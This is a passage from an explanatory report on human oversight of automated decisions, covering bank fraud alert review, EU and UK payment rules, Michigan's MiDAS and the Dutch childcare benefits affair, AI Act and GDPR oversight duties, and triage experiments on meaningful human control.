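A detector and analyst together can stop much less fraud than the detector flags. If the bank's analysts did as well as those in the second experiment who saw the score, they would catch 49.3 percent of the 900 flagged frauds, or 444, and block 12 percent of the 9,990 flagged honest payments, or 1,199. The detector would flag 90 percent of all fraud, but the bank would stop only 44 percent and would wrongly block almost three honest payments for every fraud it stopped. This estimate may be too pessimistic,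 because the retailer's software had already rejected the most obvious frauds and left the analysts with hard cases.

### Choosing which cases reach a person

A simple threshold for sending alerts to reviewers doesn't account for differences between the reviewers or for whether they have time. Researchers have tried to improve on this with learning to defer, in which a program predicts whether the model or a person is more likely to be right about each case and assigns it accordingly.

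Early versions of these methods ignored how many cases people could handle. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* gives the example of an analyst who is better than her colleagues at everything. The early methods would send her every case, when she should get only the ones that others would probably get wrong. Suppose she errs on 5 percent of easy cases and 10 percent of hard ones, while a colleague errs on 6 and 40 percent. If each has time for one case, they make 0.16 errors on average when she takes the hard one and 0.45 when she takes the easy one.

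Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, describe a method for assigning cases to a model or to particular analysts. It learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to err on each kind of case, then looks for the assignment of all the cases that has the lowest total expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. Earlier methods needed every analyst to have judged every past case, but this one needs only one analyst's judgement per case, which is closer to what a bank would have on record.

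Limits have to apply over short periods, since an analyst who is free next week cannot help with today's alerts. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for testing such methods, therefore divides payments into batches and sets a limit for each analyst in each batch. If 20 percent of a batch of 5,000 payments goes to ten analysts, each can take 100 on average. The limits can also vary between analysts, with a standard deviation of 20 percent, and some analysts can be absent.

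Alves and colleagues tested their method with teams of nine simulated analysts, who don't get bored, rush or come to rely on the model, so the tests don't show how well the method would work with people. The method's estimate of an analyst's error rate could also go out of date. If she were assigned only the hardest cases, she would lose the easy ones that had kept her familiar with ordinary payments, much as Bainbridge's operators lost the easy parts of their work.

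Even with these methods, analysts see only the payments the software selects, so a new type of fraud that the model scores as harmless never reaches them. The bank could have analysts check a random sample of released payments, but this is a very inefficient way to find missed fraud. In the example with 10,890 alerts, the other 989,110 payments contain 100 frauds, or about one in 9,900. At five minutes per payment, an analyst would need 824 hours on average to find one. Customer reports will usually reveal a missed fraud sooner, but only after the money has gone.

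### Letting a language model clear the alerts

A bank can also have a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, read each alert with the customer's history and close those it considers harmless. Unlike a score, the model can write out its reasons. Suppose it correctly closes 80 percent of the false alerts and wrongly closes 5 percent of the real ones. People then have 2,853 alerts to review instead of 10,890, which takes 238 hours instead of 908, and 30 percent of the remaining alerts are fraud. But the model also closes 45 real frauds a day, so unless someone checks the closed alerts, the bank still misses fraud, only at a different stage.

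Checking the closed alerts is at least practical. Of the 8,037 alerts the model closes each day, about one in 179 is a fraud, so an analyst who reviewed them at random would take about 15 hours on average to find one, instead of 824. The check would be less reliable if she saw the model's written reasons first. The analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment became more confident with explanations but no better at deciding, and a fluent paragraph might well be more persuasive than a list of six features. She could avoid this by making her own decision before reading the model's.

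### Ten seconds in the European Union

All of these methods depend on someone having time to look before the money moves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires instant euro payments to reach the recipient within ten seconds of the sender's bank receiving the order, at any hour of any day. Banks in the euro area have had to accept these payments since January 2025 and to let customers send them since October 2025.

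Analysts cannot review a payment within that limit. Even in the fastest condition of the two experiments, they took 43 seconds on average, not counting any wait for an analyst to become free. Software therefore has to decide alone whether to send an instant payment or reject it.

According to the regulation, banks compared the payer and recipient of every instant payment with the EU's lists of people whose assets are frozen. This flagged a very high number of payments, and the large majority turned out to involve nobody on the lists. Staff could not check the flagged payments before the deadline, so banks rejected them and no backlog built up.

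The EU's solution was to require banks to check their customers against these lists at least once a day and to forbid them from repeating the check during an instant payment. If a customer's name resembles one on a list, an employee can now investigate without a ten-second deadline. Checks for fraud and money laundering still apply to individual payments and are harder to do in advance, because a customer with a clean record can be tricked at any time.

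The EU has moved some of the judgement about fraud to the payer. Before she authorises a transfer, her bank must check whether the recipient's name matches the account number and warn her if it does not. The ten seconds have not started at that point, so she can take as long as she likes. The warning should help against a false invoice with a changed account number, but it will help less if a fraudster has told her to expect it and ignore it.

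### Up to four business days in the United Kingdom

Since 30 October 2024, UK banks have been able to delay outgoing payments for longer, until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order, if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. The change is a response to authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending them money. A minister quoted in EMM Legal's *The New Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* said the extra time would help banks "break the fraudster's spell before money is sent".

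*Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), sets out the conditions for the delay. A bank may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or the recipient's bank, and must send the payment as soon as it establishes that it should. It must tell the payer about the delay and the reason for it, unless that would be unlawful or the bank begins to suspect the payer too. It must also cover any interest or charges the payer incurs because of the delay.

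An alert alone does not justify delaying a payment. The FCA says an unusual payment is only a reason to enquire further, and that suspicion needs an objective factual basis. Its draft included a list of risk factors, but many firms objected, partly because the list might encourage banks to delay any payment that matched an item on it. The FCA removed the list and left more to the banks' judgement.

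The bank must establish its grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order, so a backlog can make the power to delay a payment useless. After the bank with 120 analysts has been falling behind for 25 days, a new alert waits two days, which is too late to begin a delay. Analysts can use the four days to investigate only if someone opens the alert soon enough to form a suspicion.

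The UK approach makes some honest customers wait, and nobody can judge whether it is worthwhile without knowing how many. The FCA tells banks to record why they delayed each payment, for how long, and whether it later went through. If a high share went through, banks might be delaying payments too readily, or staff might have failed to persuade victims, so the figures would need to be compared with later reports of fraud.

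### Who pays for a missed fraud

How much a bank will spend on careful review also depends on who bears the loss. Payment fraud in the European Economic Area came to about €4.2 billion in 2024, according to a joint report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank that Mondaq's *Reviewing EU Payments, Crypto-Assets And AI-linked Fraud Trends* summarises. Customers bore around 85 percent of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers, according to a consultant citing the same report in The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026). A bank that bears little of the loss has only a weak incentive to review alerts carefully, as does a reviewer who faces no consequences for a missed error.

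A new EU Payment Services Regulation would partly change this by requiring banks to refund customers in full when a fraudster poses as their bank, provided the customers promptly report the fraud to the bank and the police. The European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026, and most of the rules would apply from late 2028 or 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026).

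The recipient's bank would also have to freeze any transaction it found suspicious, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. Depending on how banks apply this rule, a freeze could give an analyst time to review a payment after the sender's bank has released it but before a criminal can withdraw the money. The refund right would not cover investment or romance scams, so banks would have less financial reason to spend an analyst's time on those.

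## Benefit-fraud systems and the legal duty of human review

A fraud analyst at a bank has a few minutes for each alert, and an instant payment has to arrive within ten seconds. Staff at a benefits agency can often take weeks, because the agency usually investigates suspected fraud long after it has paid the money. Even so, benefits reviewers in Michigan and the Netherlands let thousands of people face wrongful demands for money, which suggests that lack of time is not the main reason supervisors miss errors.

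### How MiDAS inferred fraud

Around 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find and punish fraud. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five former claimants, describes how it worked. MiDAS compared employers' wage reports with what people had stated when claiming benefits. If it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, with a deadline of 10 days to answer online or 14 days by post.

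If the claimant didn't answer the questions in time, MiDAS recorded that she had deliberately misled the agency. If she did answer, some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she also indicated that she hadn't meant to give false information. MiDAS then sent notices demanding repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. She had 30 days to appeal. After that, the agency could take her tax refunds and part of her wages.

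The court described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system followed logic trees, which are fixed sequences of rules, that the agency had supplied. None of the rules could establish intent to deceive, which separates fraud from a mistake.

Some discrepancies came from how the agency calculated weekly wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week, so the agency spread the wages evenly over the quarter. A hypothetical woman earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. Her employer reports $6,500 for the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, that becomes $500 a week, so she seems to have hidden $500 in wages in every week she claimed.

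Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, received a notice that listed her wages as exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks. The agency demanded $4,706 for those weeks and a penalty of $18,824. Cole argued that the figures came from averaging, and the court found some evidence that they did. Her case shows how little the agency needed to accuse her, but it doesn't show that she was innocent, because she had admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy.

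### Cases that staff had handled

In August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped using MiDAS alone to decide fraud cases. It later reviewed the unappealed fraud findings from the previous two years and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
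|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

The better-known figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier state review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) still gives it as the system's error rate, but the 85 percent figure is more reliable because it covers all the automatic findings that people had not appealed.

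According to the agency, claimants in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. MiDAS could therefore correctly detect a discrepancy in the records but wrongly classify it as fraud.

Staff may well have prevented some errors, since the agency reversed a much smaller share of the findings they had worked on. But the agency didn't refer cases to investigators at random, so the investigators may have received cases with better evidence. Even so, 44 percent is a very high error rate for fraud accusations that a person had supposedly examined.

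In some cases, human involvement was slight. An employee opened the three fraud cases against Kristen Mendyk, but the decisions are recorded under "batch", the label for automatic steps. The cases went from awaiting a decision to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness still said that an examiner had made the decisions.

Michelle Davison's case is more troubling because employees' names appear beside all but one of the steps in the file. The agency sent the questionnaire to an address where she said she no longer lived, and a notice sent there came back as undeliverable in November 2014. She phoned in December with a new address, but nobody sent the questionnaire again, and the agency issued another fraud finding in January. The staff had two months after the notice came back to realize that she might never have seen their questions. She won her appeal in 2017.

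### Why the staff did not correct the program

A second person can catch an error only if she uses different information or a different rule, and Michigan's staff often had neither. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (E.D. Mich. 2022), the judge cites testimony that the agency set the rules that both MiDAS and human adjudicators applied. An employee who followed the logic tree for an unanswered questionnaire had to find fraud, however carefully she read the file.

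By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 47.5 percent of them. The averaging of quarterly wages accounted for 72 percent of these reversals, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Out of every 100 findings it reviewed, the agency therefore reversed about 34 because of averaging and 13 for other reasons. An investigator who caught every other kind of error but kept averaging wages would still have left those 34 unsound findings in place.

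Some of those 34 people may have worked while claiming benefits. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers were often reluctant to provide. But if the agency can't tell whether someone worked in a given week, it has no basis for accusing them of lying about it.

The missing information was sometimes easy to get. In 15 percent of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5 percent, the information had arrived after the original decision and was already on file. In December 2014, the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, who protested online before the deadline, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The agency took his tax refund the following June. In September, it reviewed what he had sent, declared its decisions void and returned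 the money.

U.S. Department of Labor guidance now addresses both problems. If a state's wage records suggest an overpayment, the state must try to verify the weekly earnings with the employer and must let the claimant respond before deciding. The department also tells states to verify other computer matches independently before cutting off benefits. These duties give the reviewer evidence that the program did not use, which she would not get if she only had to sign the decision.

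CSG Government Solutions, which advised on the project, observed that the agency's employees were reluctant to find fraud because they considered it too punitive, and recommended that the agency "reverse" this culture. That reluctance was arguably the moral judgement a human reviewer is supposed to contribute.

CSG recommended partial automation, in which MiDAS would propose decisions for an examiner to review. If the examiner disagreed, a manager would have to approve her decision. The court's account does not establish that the agency adopted this procedure. Because an examiner could accept an accusation without explaining herself, such a rule would make rejecting one more work, adding to the effort that already discourages people from checking.

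The consequences for the agency came late. Claimants waited nearly nine years for the state to agree to a $20 million settlement, the University of Michigan's Ford School reports. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state. In 2023, a federal appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). An employee approving accusations in 2014 had little reason to expect that she would face consequences for a wrong one.

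According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), trained staff have investigated and decided every fraud case since August 2015, contacting the claimant or employer if they need more information. Michigan has also banned fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy found by a computer. The new procedure is much better than the old one, mainly because it requires someone to ask questions.

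### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013, it used a risk classification model to help choose which applications to check. Unlike MiDAS, the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It gave each application a risk score, and an official reviewed those with the highest scores.

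Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that this official received no information about why an application had scored highly, so she didn't know whether the reason was an implausible number of childcare hours or a low income. She could examine the family's documents, but she couldn't judge whether there had been a good reason to select the family. A reviewer who starts with an unexplained warning may well read an ordinary gap in the paperwork as confirmation of it.

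One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. An official who saw only the score could not have objected to the use of nationality.

Much of the harm had other causes, however. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. Parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs often had to repay the entire benefit. For example, a family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 of its own contribution might owe all €10,000. The highest administrative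 court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

The tax authority also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the childcare agency they used. Better explanations of the model's scores would not have protected these parents, because the investigations began with suspicions about the agency. Better explanations would also not have changed the repayment rule, under which a reviewer who fully understood a family's case could still have sent them a ruinous bill.

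Pressure also came from above. Amnesty describes an incentive to recover enough money to justify the cost of fighting fraud. In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to let a person influence the outcome. Palmen could write a memo, and a Michigan examiner could open a file and enter a decision, but neither could change the rule. Unlike the supervisors in the driving experiments, these officials had enough time, but they lacked a reason for the accusation, permission to reject it, or an employer who wanted them to reject it.

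### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

They must also be able to remain aware that they may be prone to automation bias. This awareness offers modest protection, since participants in the flight simulation knew their aid could fail and many still missed its failures.

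Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. This addresses the failures in Michigan and the Netherlands more directly, because it makes the employer responsible for whether a reviewer can disagree with the system. But neither article specifies what share of errors the overseer must catch.

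These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include decisions about public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Systems outside the duty

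Jonker and colleagues' two examples, the fraud detector and the automated car, fall largely outside Article 14. The Act classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts AI that detects financial fraud. Article 14 therefore does not require human oversight of a bank's payment-fraud detector, even if the detector blocks thousands of honest customers.

The AI Act leaves road vehicles to their own EU safety legislation. It only requires the EU to take Article 14 and the other requirements for high-risk systems into account when adopting certain new rules under that legislation. Until the EU adopts such rules, a carmaker's duties towards the driver come from vehicle regulations, such as the one on automated lane-keeping.

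The Act covers AI that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Dutch risk model would probably be covered, and an official who did not know why it had selected a family could hardly interpret its output correctly.

A European version of MiDAS might fall outside the Act, though, because the preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and a logic tree fits that description. The makers of MiDAS insisted in court that it used no artificial intelligence. The judge replied that this missed the point, because the claimants were complaining about the rigid application of the rules. The same is true of oversight, since a person forced to apply a bad rule is no better off when the rule is simple.

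### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This applies to simple programs as well as AI. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

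Because the restriction covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation might try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve" after every automated decision. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities said that a token gesture isn't enough and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office also insists that human input must be "meaningful" (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026).

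By this standard, Mendyk's case was a solely automated decision, because the employee who opened the file did not decide anything. Davison's case is harder to classify because her examiners apparently acted at almost every step, but had no real authority if the logic tree dictated the result. An inspector could not have learned this from the names in the file alone.

In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. So a company can't always avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to a person at another organisation. The ruling makes the reviewer's actual behaviour important, but organisations often have no record of how often reviewers depart from the score, or why.

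### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such rules can make matters worse. He examined 41 policy documents and found that they relied on the untested assumption that "people are able to effectively oversee algorithmic decision-making". If people cannot do this, the rules do not protect the public but still make a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can then adopt the system and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

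According to Sterz and colleagues, Green therefore calls for institutions to oversee the use of algorithms and for evidence that people can supervise a system before anyone requires them to. Michigan's agency would have had difficulty providing that evidence, because it could have shown that employees took part in thousands of decisions but not that their involvement made the decisions sound.

Wilson and colleagues agree with Green and call the practice "humanwashing", after "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They argue that "human in the loop" often means only that a person was nearby. In support, they cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and the combination did worse where the AI alone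 was better than the people.

The comparison doesn't establish Wilson and colleagues' inference that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. Suppose a person is right 70 percent of the time, an AI 72 percent and the two together 76 percent. If a better AI is right 90 percent of the time and the pair 85 percent, adding the person now lowers accuracy, but the pair's decisions are still better than before. The review is good evidence that adding a person doesn't automatically improve a decision. It doesn't consider whether someone will listen to a benefits claimant's explanation, which may be what she cares about most.

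Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism but think the evidence is mixed. People have caught automated systems' errors in some studies, and design can help. In one method they describe, a program offers a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the decision is automatic. Otherwise, a person chooses one. In some tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from such a set. But the method depends on the options the designers allow. If a benefits program were trained on records that labelled honest mistakes as fraud, its set might never include "mistake".

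Gaube and colleagues reply more broadly that oversight should never depend on a single reviewer alone. They propose at least three layers: people who correct individual outputs, people who look for patterns across many cases and can redesign the system, and compliance officers who enforce the law. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, rather than by whether a person was present.

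In Michigan, an examiner with one file could not have known that averaging wages was producing thousands of unsound accusations. In a second layer of review, somebody who compared a few hundred files with employers' weekly records would have seen it. Unlike an examiner, an auditor could also question the rules. The state's Auditor General reported on MiDAS in June 2015, and the agency switched off its automatic fraud decisions two months later, though the timing doesn't prove that the report was the reason.

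This framework, proposed in early 2026, presents the conditions for effective oversight as still an open question. It therefore describes what good oversight might look like without showing that agencies will pay for it. Green's demand for evidence would be a useful addition, and an agency could meet it before launch. The agency could test its reviewers on several hundred old cases, under the deadlines and targets they would have at work, and count both the wrong accusations they reject and the correct findings they overturn.

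The agency would have to take the correct answers for the test from outside its own system, for instance from appeal judgments or weekly pay records. If Michigan had graded the test with its own logic trees, it would have marked an examiner correct for accusing everyone who failed to answer a questionnaire.

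## Moral decisions shared with a machine: the triage experiments

The benefits officials in Michigan and the Netherlands had time to judge whether an accusation was fair, but little power to act on their judgement. A doctor choosing which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed has that power, but may have only seconds to decide. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and Delft University of Technology have studied how a machine could share such decisions while a person stays in control.

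### Four ways to divide the work

*Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) compares four ways to divide moral decisions between people and machines, using surveillance drones and surgical robots as examples. The paper distinguishes making a moral decision from noticing that one is needed. If nobody notices, the machine still does something, and so makes the decision by default.

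| Arrangement | What the person does | What the machine does | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decides | Watches all the work and takes over moral decisions | Ordinary work | Overload, or too little to do |
| Supported | Watches only for moral questions and decides them | Ordinary work, and explains the situation when interrupted | Too little to do, biased explanations |
| Coactive | Does other things until called, then decides with the machine | Ordinary work, and notices moral questions | Slow handover, biased explanations, no way to step in uncalled |
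| Autonomous | States her values beforehand | Everything else | Values that are hard to state or that change |

In the first arrangement, an operator might follow several drones and step in whenever one is about to profile or warn a member of the public. As the number of drones grows, she understands each situation less well. She may become distracted or drowsy if she has too little to do.

In the second, a surgeon might interrupt a robot to treat a complication. The robot would remind her that the patient had refused treatment that would leave him with a very poor quality of life. The reminder could stop her from acting on instinct, but a machine that selects what to remind her of can also steer her decision. The researchers suspect that watching for moral questions alone could be as demanding as watching everything. They are probably right, since it is hard to spot a moral problem in work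 one isn't following.

In the coactive arrangement, the surgeon no longer has to monitor the machine, but she needs time to catch up when it alerts her, like a driver after a take-over request. The researchers considered the autonomous arrangement impossible with the technology of the time.

Jonker and colleagues cite this analysis for their remark that people may become distracted or unmotivated when moral questions are rare. Jonker and one of her two co-authors also helped write the analysis. It contains no experiment, and it mentions distraction and drowsiness but not motivation, so the claim about motivation rests on reasoning. The monitoring experiments make that claim plausible, but they tested whether people notice a signal, not whether they are willing to think about a dilemma.

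### Seven health professionals and a shortage of beds

A year later, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, reported how seven health professionals in the Netherlands worked in three such arrangements. Four had volunteered in roles that involved triage, the sorting of patients by their need for care, and three worked in hospitals. In a simulated pandemic, they sent each patient to intensive care, to a ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients deteriorated while they waited, so deciding slowly also had moral consequences.

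Each professional first sorted 16 patients alone, then 16 more in each arrangement:

- With advice, the machine recommended a place and estimated the patient's chances of survival, and the professional decided.
- With divided work, the machine proposed which patients each of them should handle, and the professional could change the division.
- With the autonomous machine, the professional watched it decide and could not overrule it.

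The participants thought aloud as they worked, filled in short questionnaires and then gave interviews. When the machine gave them advice, they felt in control, and all seven felt strongly responsible for the patients. Five ranked this arrangement first.

When the work was divided, most people (five) found it hard to keep an overview. The machine's decisions used up beds that they needed for their own patients, so they felt they had to watch its patients too. Two people said they did not feel this pressure because they had seen the machine follow their values. These counts add up to seven, but a technical fault had kept one person out of this round, so at least one count must be wrong.

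The participants all found the autonomous arrangement uncomfortable, and they did not feel responsible for the machine's decisions. The machine used answers they had given beforehand to questions about their values, but none of them felt that this gave them control.

Four of the professionals also said they felt unmotivated to supervise the autonomous machine. They blamed the pace, which caused stress and made them lose their overview. Jonker and colleagues offer the opposite explanation, that people lose motivation when moral questions are rare, but such questions were frequent in this task. The experiment doesn't refute their explanation, because it did not vary how often dilemmas came up, but it shows that someone can also lose the motivation to supervise because too much is happening. Being unable to intervene may also have contributed. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that people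 who do not feel responsible for a machine's behaviour will lack the motivation to control it.

### Explanations that nobody had time to read

The machine could display its confidence level, the facts that had influenced its choice, or the reason it had selected one option over another. Participants rarely used these explanations while they worked, though they said afterwards that the explanations were useful. One said that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients.

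Some also trusted the machine more than they should have. The researchers had built its advice from the answers of ten people with no medical expertise, who had sorted the patients as if beds were unlimited. Many nevertheless assumed that the advice represented what doctors in general would do, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best." When the advice differed from their own opinion, they took that as a sign to change their decision.

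Explanations are supposed to reveal this kind of mistake, but people who already trust the advice have little reason to spend time on them. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a student thesis at Radboud University, describes a similar triage task in which participants who received biased advice without explanations did not correct for the bias.

### What the machine treated as a moral question

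In the other two arrangements, the machine calculated a score for each patient. Severe symptoms counted for 3 points, average symptoms for 2 and mild ones for 1. Each participant had said whether age, profession, gender and family situation should affect priority, and in which direction. For each factor the participant had chosen, the machine added 0.25 if the patient was in the preferred group and subtracted 0.25 if not. A score of at least 2.5 meant intensive care, and a score from 1.5 up to 2.5 meant the ward.

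Suppose a participant gave priority to people under 60, medical staff, women and parents. A severely ill man of 70 with no children and no medical job would score 3 − 1 = 2 and go to the ward. A female nurse of 40 with average symptoms and no children would score 2 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 2.5 and qualify for intensive care. The participant may not have meant these preferences to outweigh a difference in severity. The questionnaire had no question about this, and the researchers had chosen the weights.

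When the work was divided, the machine passed patients to the participant if they had the same score and only one bed was left. The man of 70 and the nurse have different scores, so the machine would not have classified the choice between them as a moral one. The participant could have taken over both patients, but only if she had noticed the problem herself, on a screen most participants struggled to follow.

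### Feeling in control and being in control

Almost all the findings from the seven professionals are reports of how they felt. The researchers did not publish how often people changed their decisions after seeing the advice, how many explanations they opened, or whether their decisions followed the guidelines. Everyone went through the arrangements in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

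Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) addressed some of these problems in a larger experiment. They gave a similar task to 21 people without medical training and varied the order of the three arrangements. A medical expert judged which decisions followed the guidelines, and a simple model of the patients' health calculated how many survived.

Only 54 percent of all decisions complied, mainly because there weren't enough beds. Compliance was highest when people divided the patients between themselves and the machine, and next highest when they decided with its advice. It was lower when people worked alone or the machine decided everything, two conditions that did not differ significantly. The two arrangements that combined people and the machine also had the most survivors.

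Yet the participants' ratings of their control did not differ significantly between the arrangements. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a real difference, and Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that one of their questions was ambiguous. Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of judging control by asking people whether they feel it. The participants also reported a lighter moral burden when the machine decided alone. A hospital that wanted to spare its staff distress might therefore choose that arrangement, although compliance was better in the other two.

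Some decisions that broke the guidelines may have been good. A participant might send a severely ill but otherwise fit patient to the ward because she expected worse cases to arrive later. The expert's standard would count this as a violation, but it could show better moral judgement than filling the bed.

The researchers also tried to measure whether decisions matched each participant's own values, on a scale from −1 to 1. The averages were close to zero in every arrangement, even when the machine decided alone using the values the participant had stated. The measure is therefore weak evidence of whether people acted on their values. The researchers think their questionnaire was unsuitable, perhaps because abstract questions do not arouse the feelings that a real dilemma does.

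### Tracking and tracing with ten seconds per patient

These experiments were meant to explore meaningful human control, which has two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system, including the people as well as the machine, to respond to the relevant moral reasons. The second, tracing, requires that someone who designs or uses the system understand the moral significance of what it does.

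The guidelines in the experiment by Van den Bosch and colleagues gave a health worker infected on duty a stronger claim to care than one infected elsewhere. The scoring rule described above uses only whether the patient has a medical profession, so the machine's recommendations cannot reflect this reason. A doctor who had ten seconds to accept or reject each recommendation could still act on it if she read the patient's history, noticed where the infection happened and overruled the score. If she approved the recommendation unread, the tracking condition would fail, even though she had a working button to reject it and the authority to press it.

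The tracing condition depends less on the doctor's speed. A hospital's ethics committee could have spent weeks on the rules, understood what the machine would do with them and accepted responsibility for the results. The committee's understanding might then satisfy the condition even if the doctor's does not. Van den Bosch and colleagues accept that people can exercise control by deciding beforehand when and how a machine may act.

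But control exercised in advance covers only the situations the committee foresaw. It also changes who should answer for a mistake. If the hospital relies on the committee's understanding but blames the doctor when a patient dies, she becomes what van der Waa and colleagues called an "ethical scapegoat" in 2020. Ten seconds may be enough for her to catch an obvious error, but no one can reasonably expect her to supply the moral understanding for the whole system.

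### A loop in which person and machine reflect together

Jonker and colleagues propose that the person and the machine should reflect together, an approach they call reflective hybrid intelligence. They start with a control loop that computer scientists designed for software that manages itself. The loop has four steps (monitoring, analysis, planning and execution), which all use a shared store of knowledge. It was meant to relieve people of managing the software, so Jonker and colleagues adapt it to include people again.

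They fill the shared store with three kinds of material from the philosopher John Rawls's method of wide reflective equilibrium. Moral principles could be rules or measures of fairness. Moral judgements could be a collection of past decisions that people found acceptable. Background theories could describe, for instance, the limits on how people and machines process information. In Rawls's method, a person who finds that a principle conflicts with a firm judgement keeps revising one or the other until they fit together.

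In a hospital, the loop might begin when the machine reports during monitoring that patients over 70 received intensive care less often than equally ill younger ones. During analysis, the doctors and the machine try to explain the difference to each other. If the doctors conclude that the rule is unfair, they plan a change with the machine's help, decide how to check its effects and record their reasons. After they carry out the change, monitoring begins again. Either the doctors or the machine can start the process, and both must check the indicators regularly, but a person makes the final decision.

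Jonker and colleagues illustrate the idea with a negotiation. A well-off user wants a deal that gives more to the needier party, and the machine shows her which offers would do so. It then flags that the other party has rejected an offer that clearly favoured him. The machine cannot find out why, so she talks to him and learns that an unequal deal hurts his pride. She adds a paid side job that he can do for her, which makes the deal equal while still meeting his needs.

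This example is hypothetical, and nobody has tested the proposed system. It is also a favourable case, because the user can pause the negotiation and talk. The loop requires explanations in both directions, questions about those explanations and sometimes advice from outside experts, whereas the professionals in the triage experiment didn't have time to read a few lines of text. Joint reflection could therefore improve the rules before or after a shift, but it is little help during triage if a doctor has ten seconds per patient.

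### Machines that ask questions

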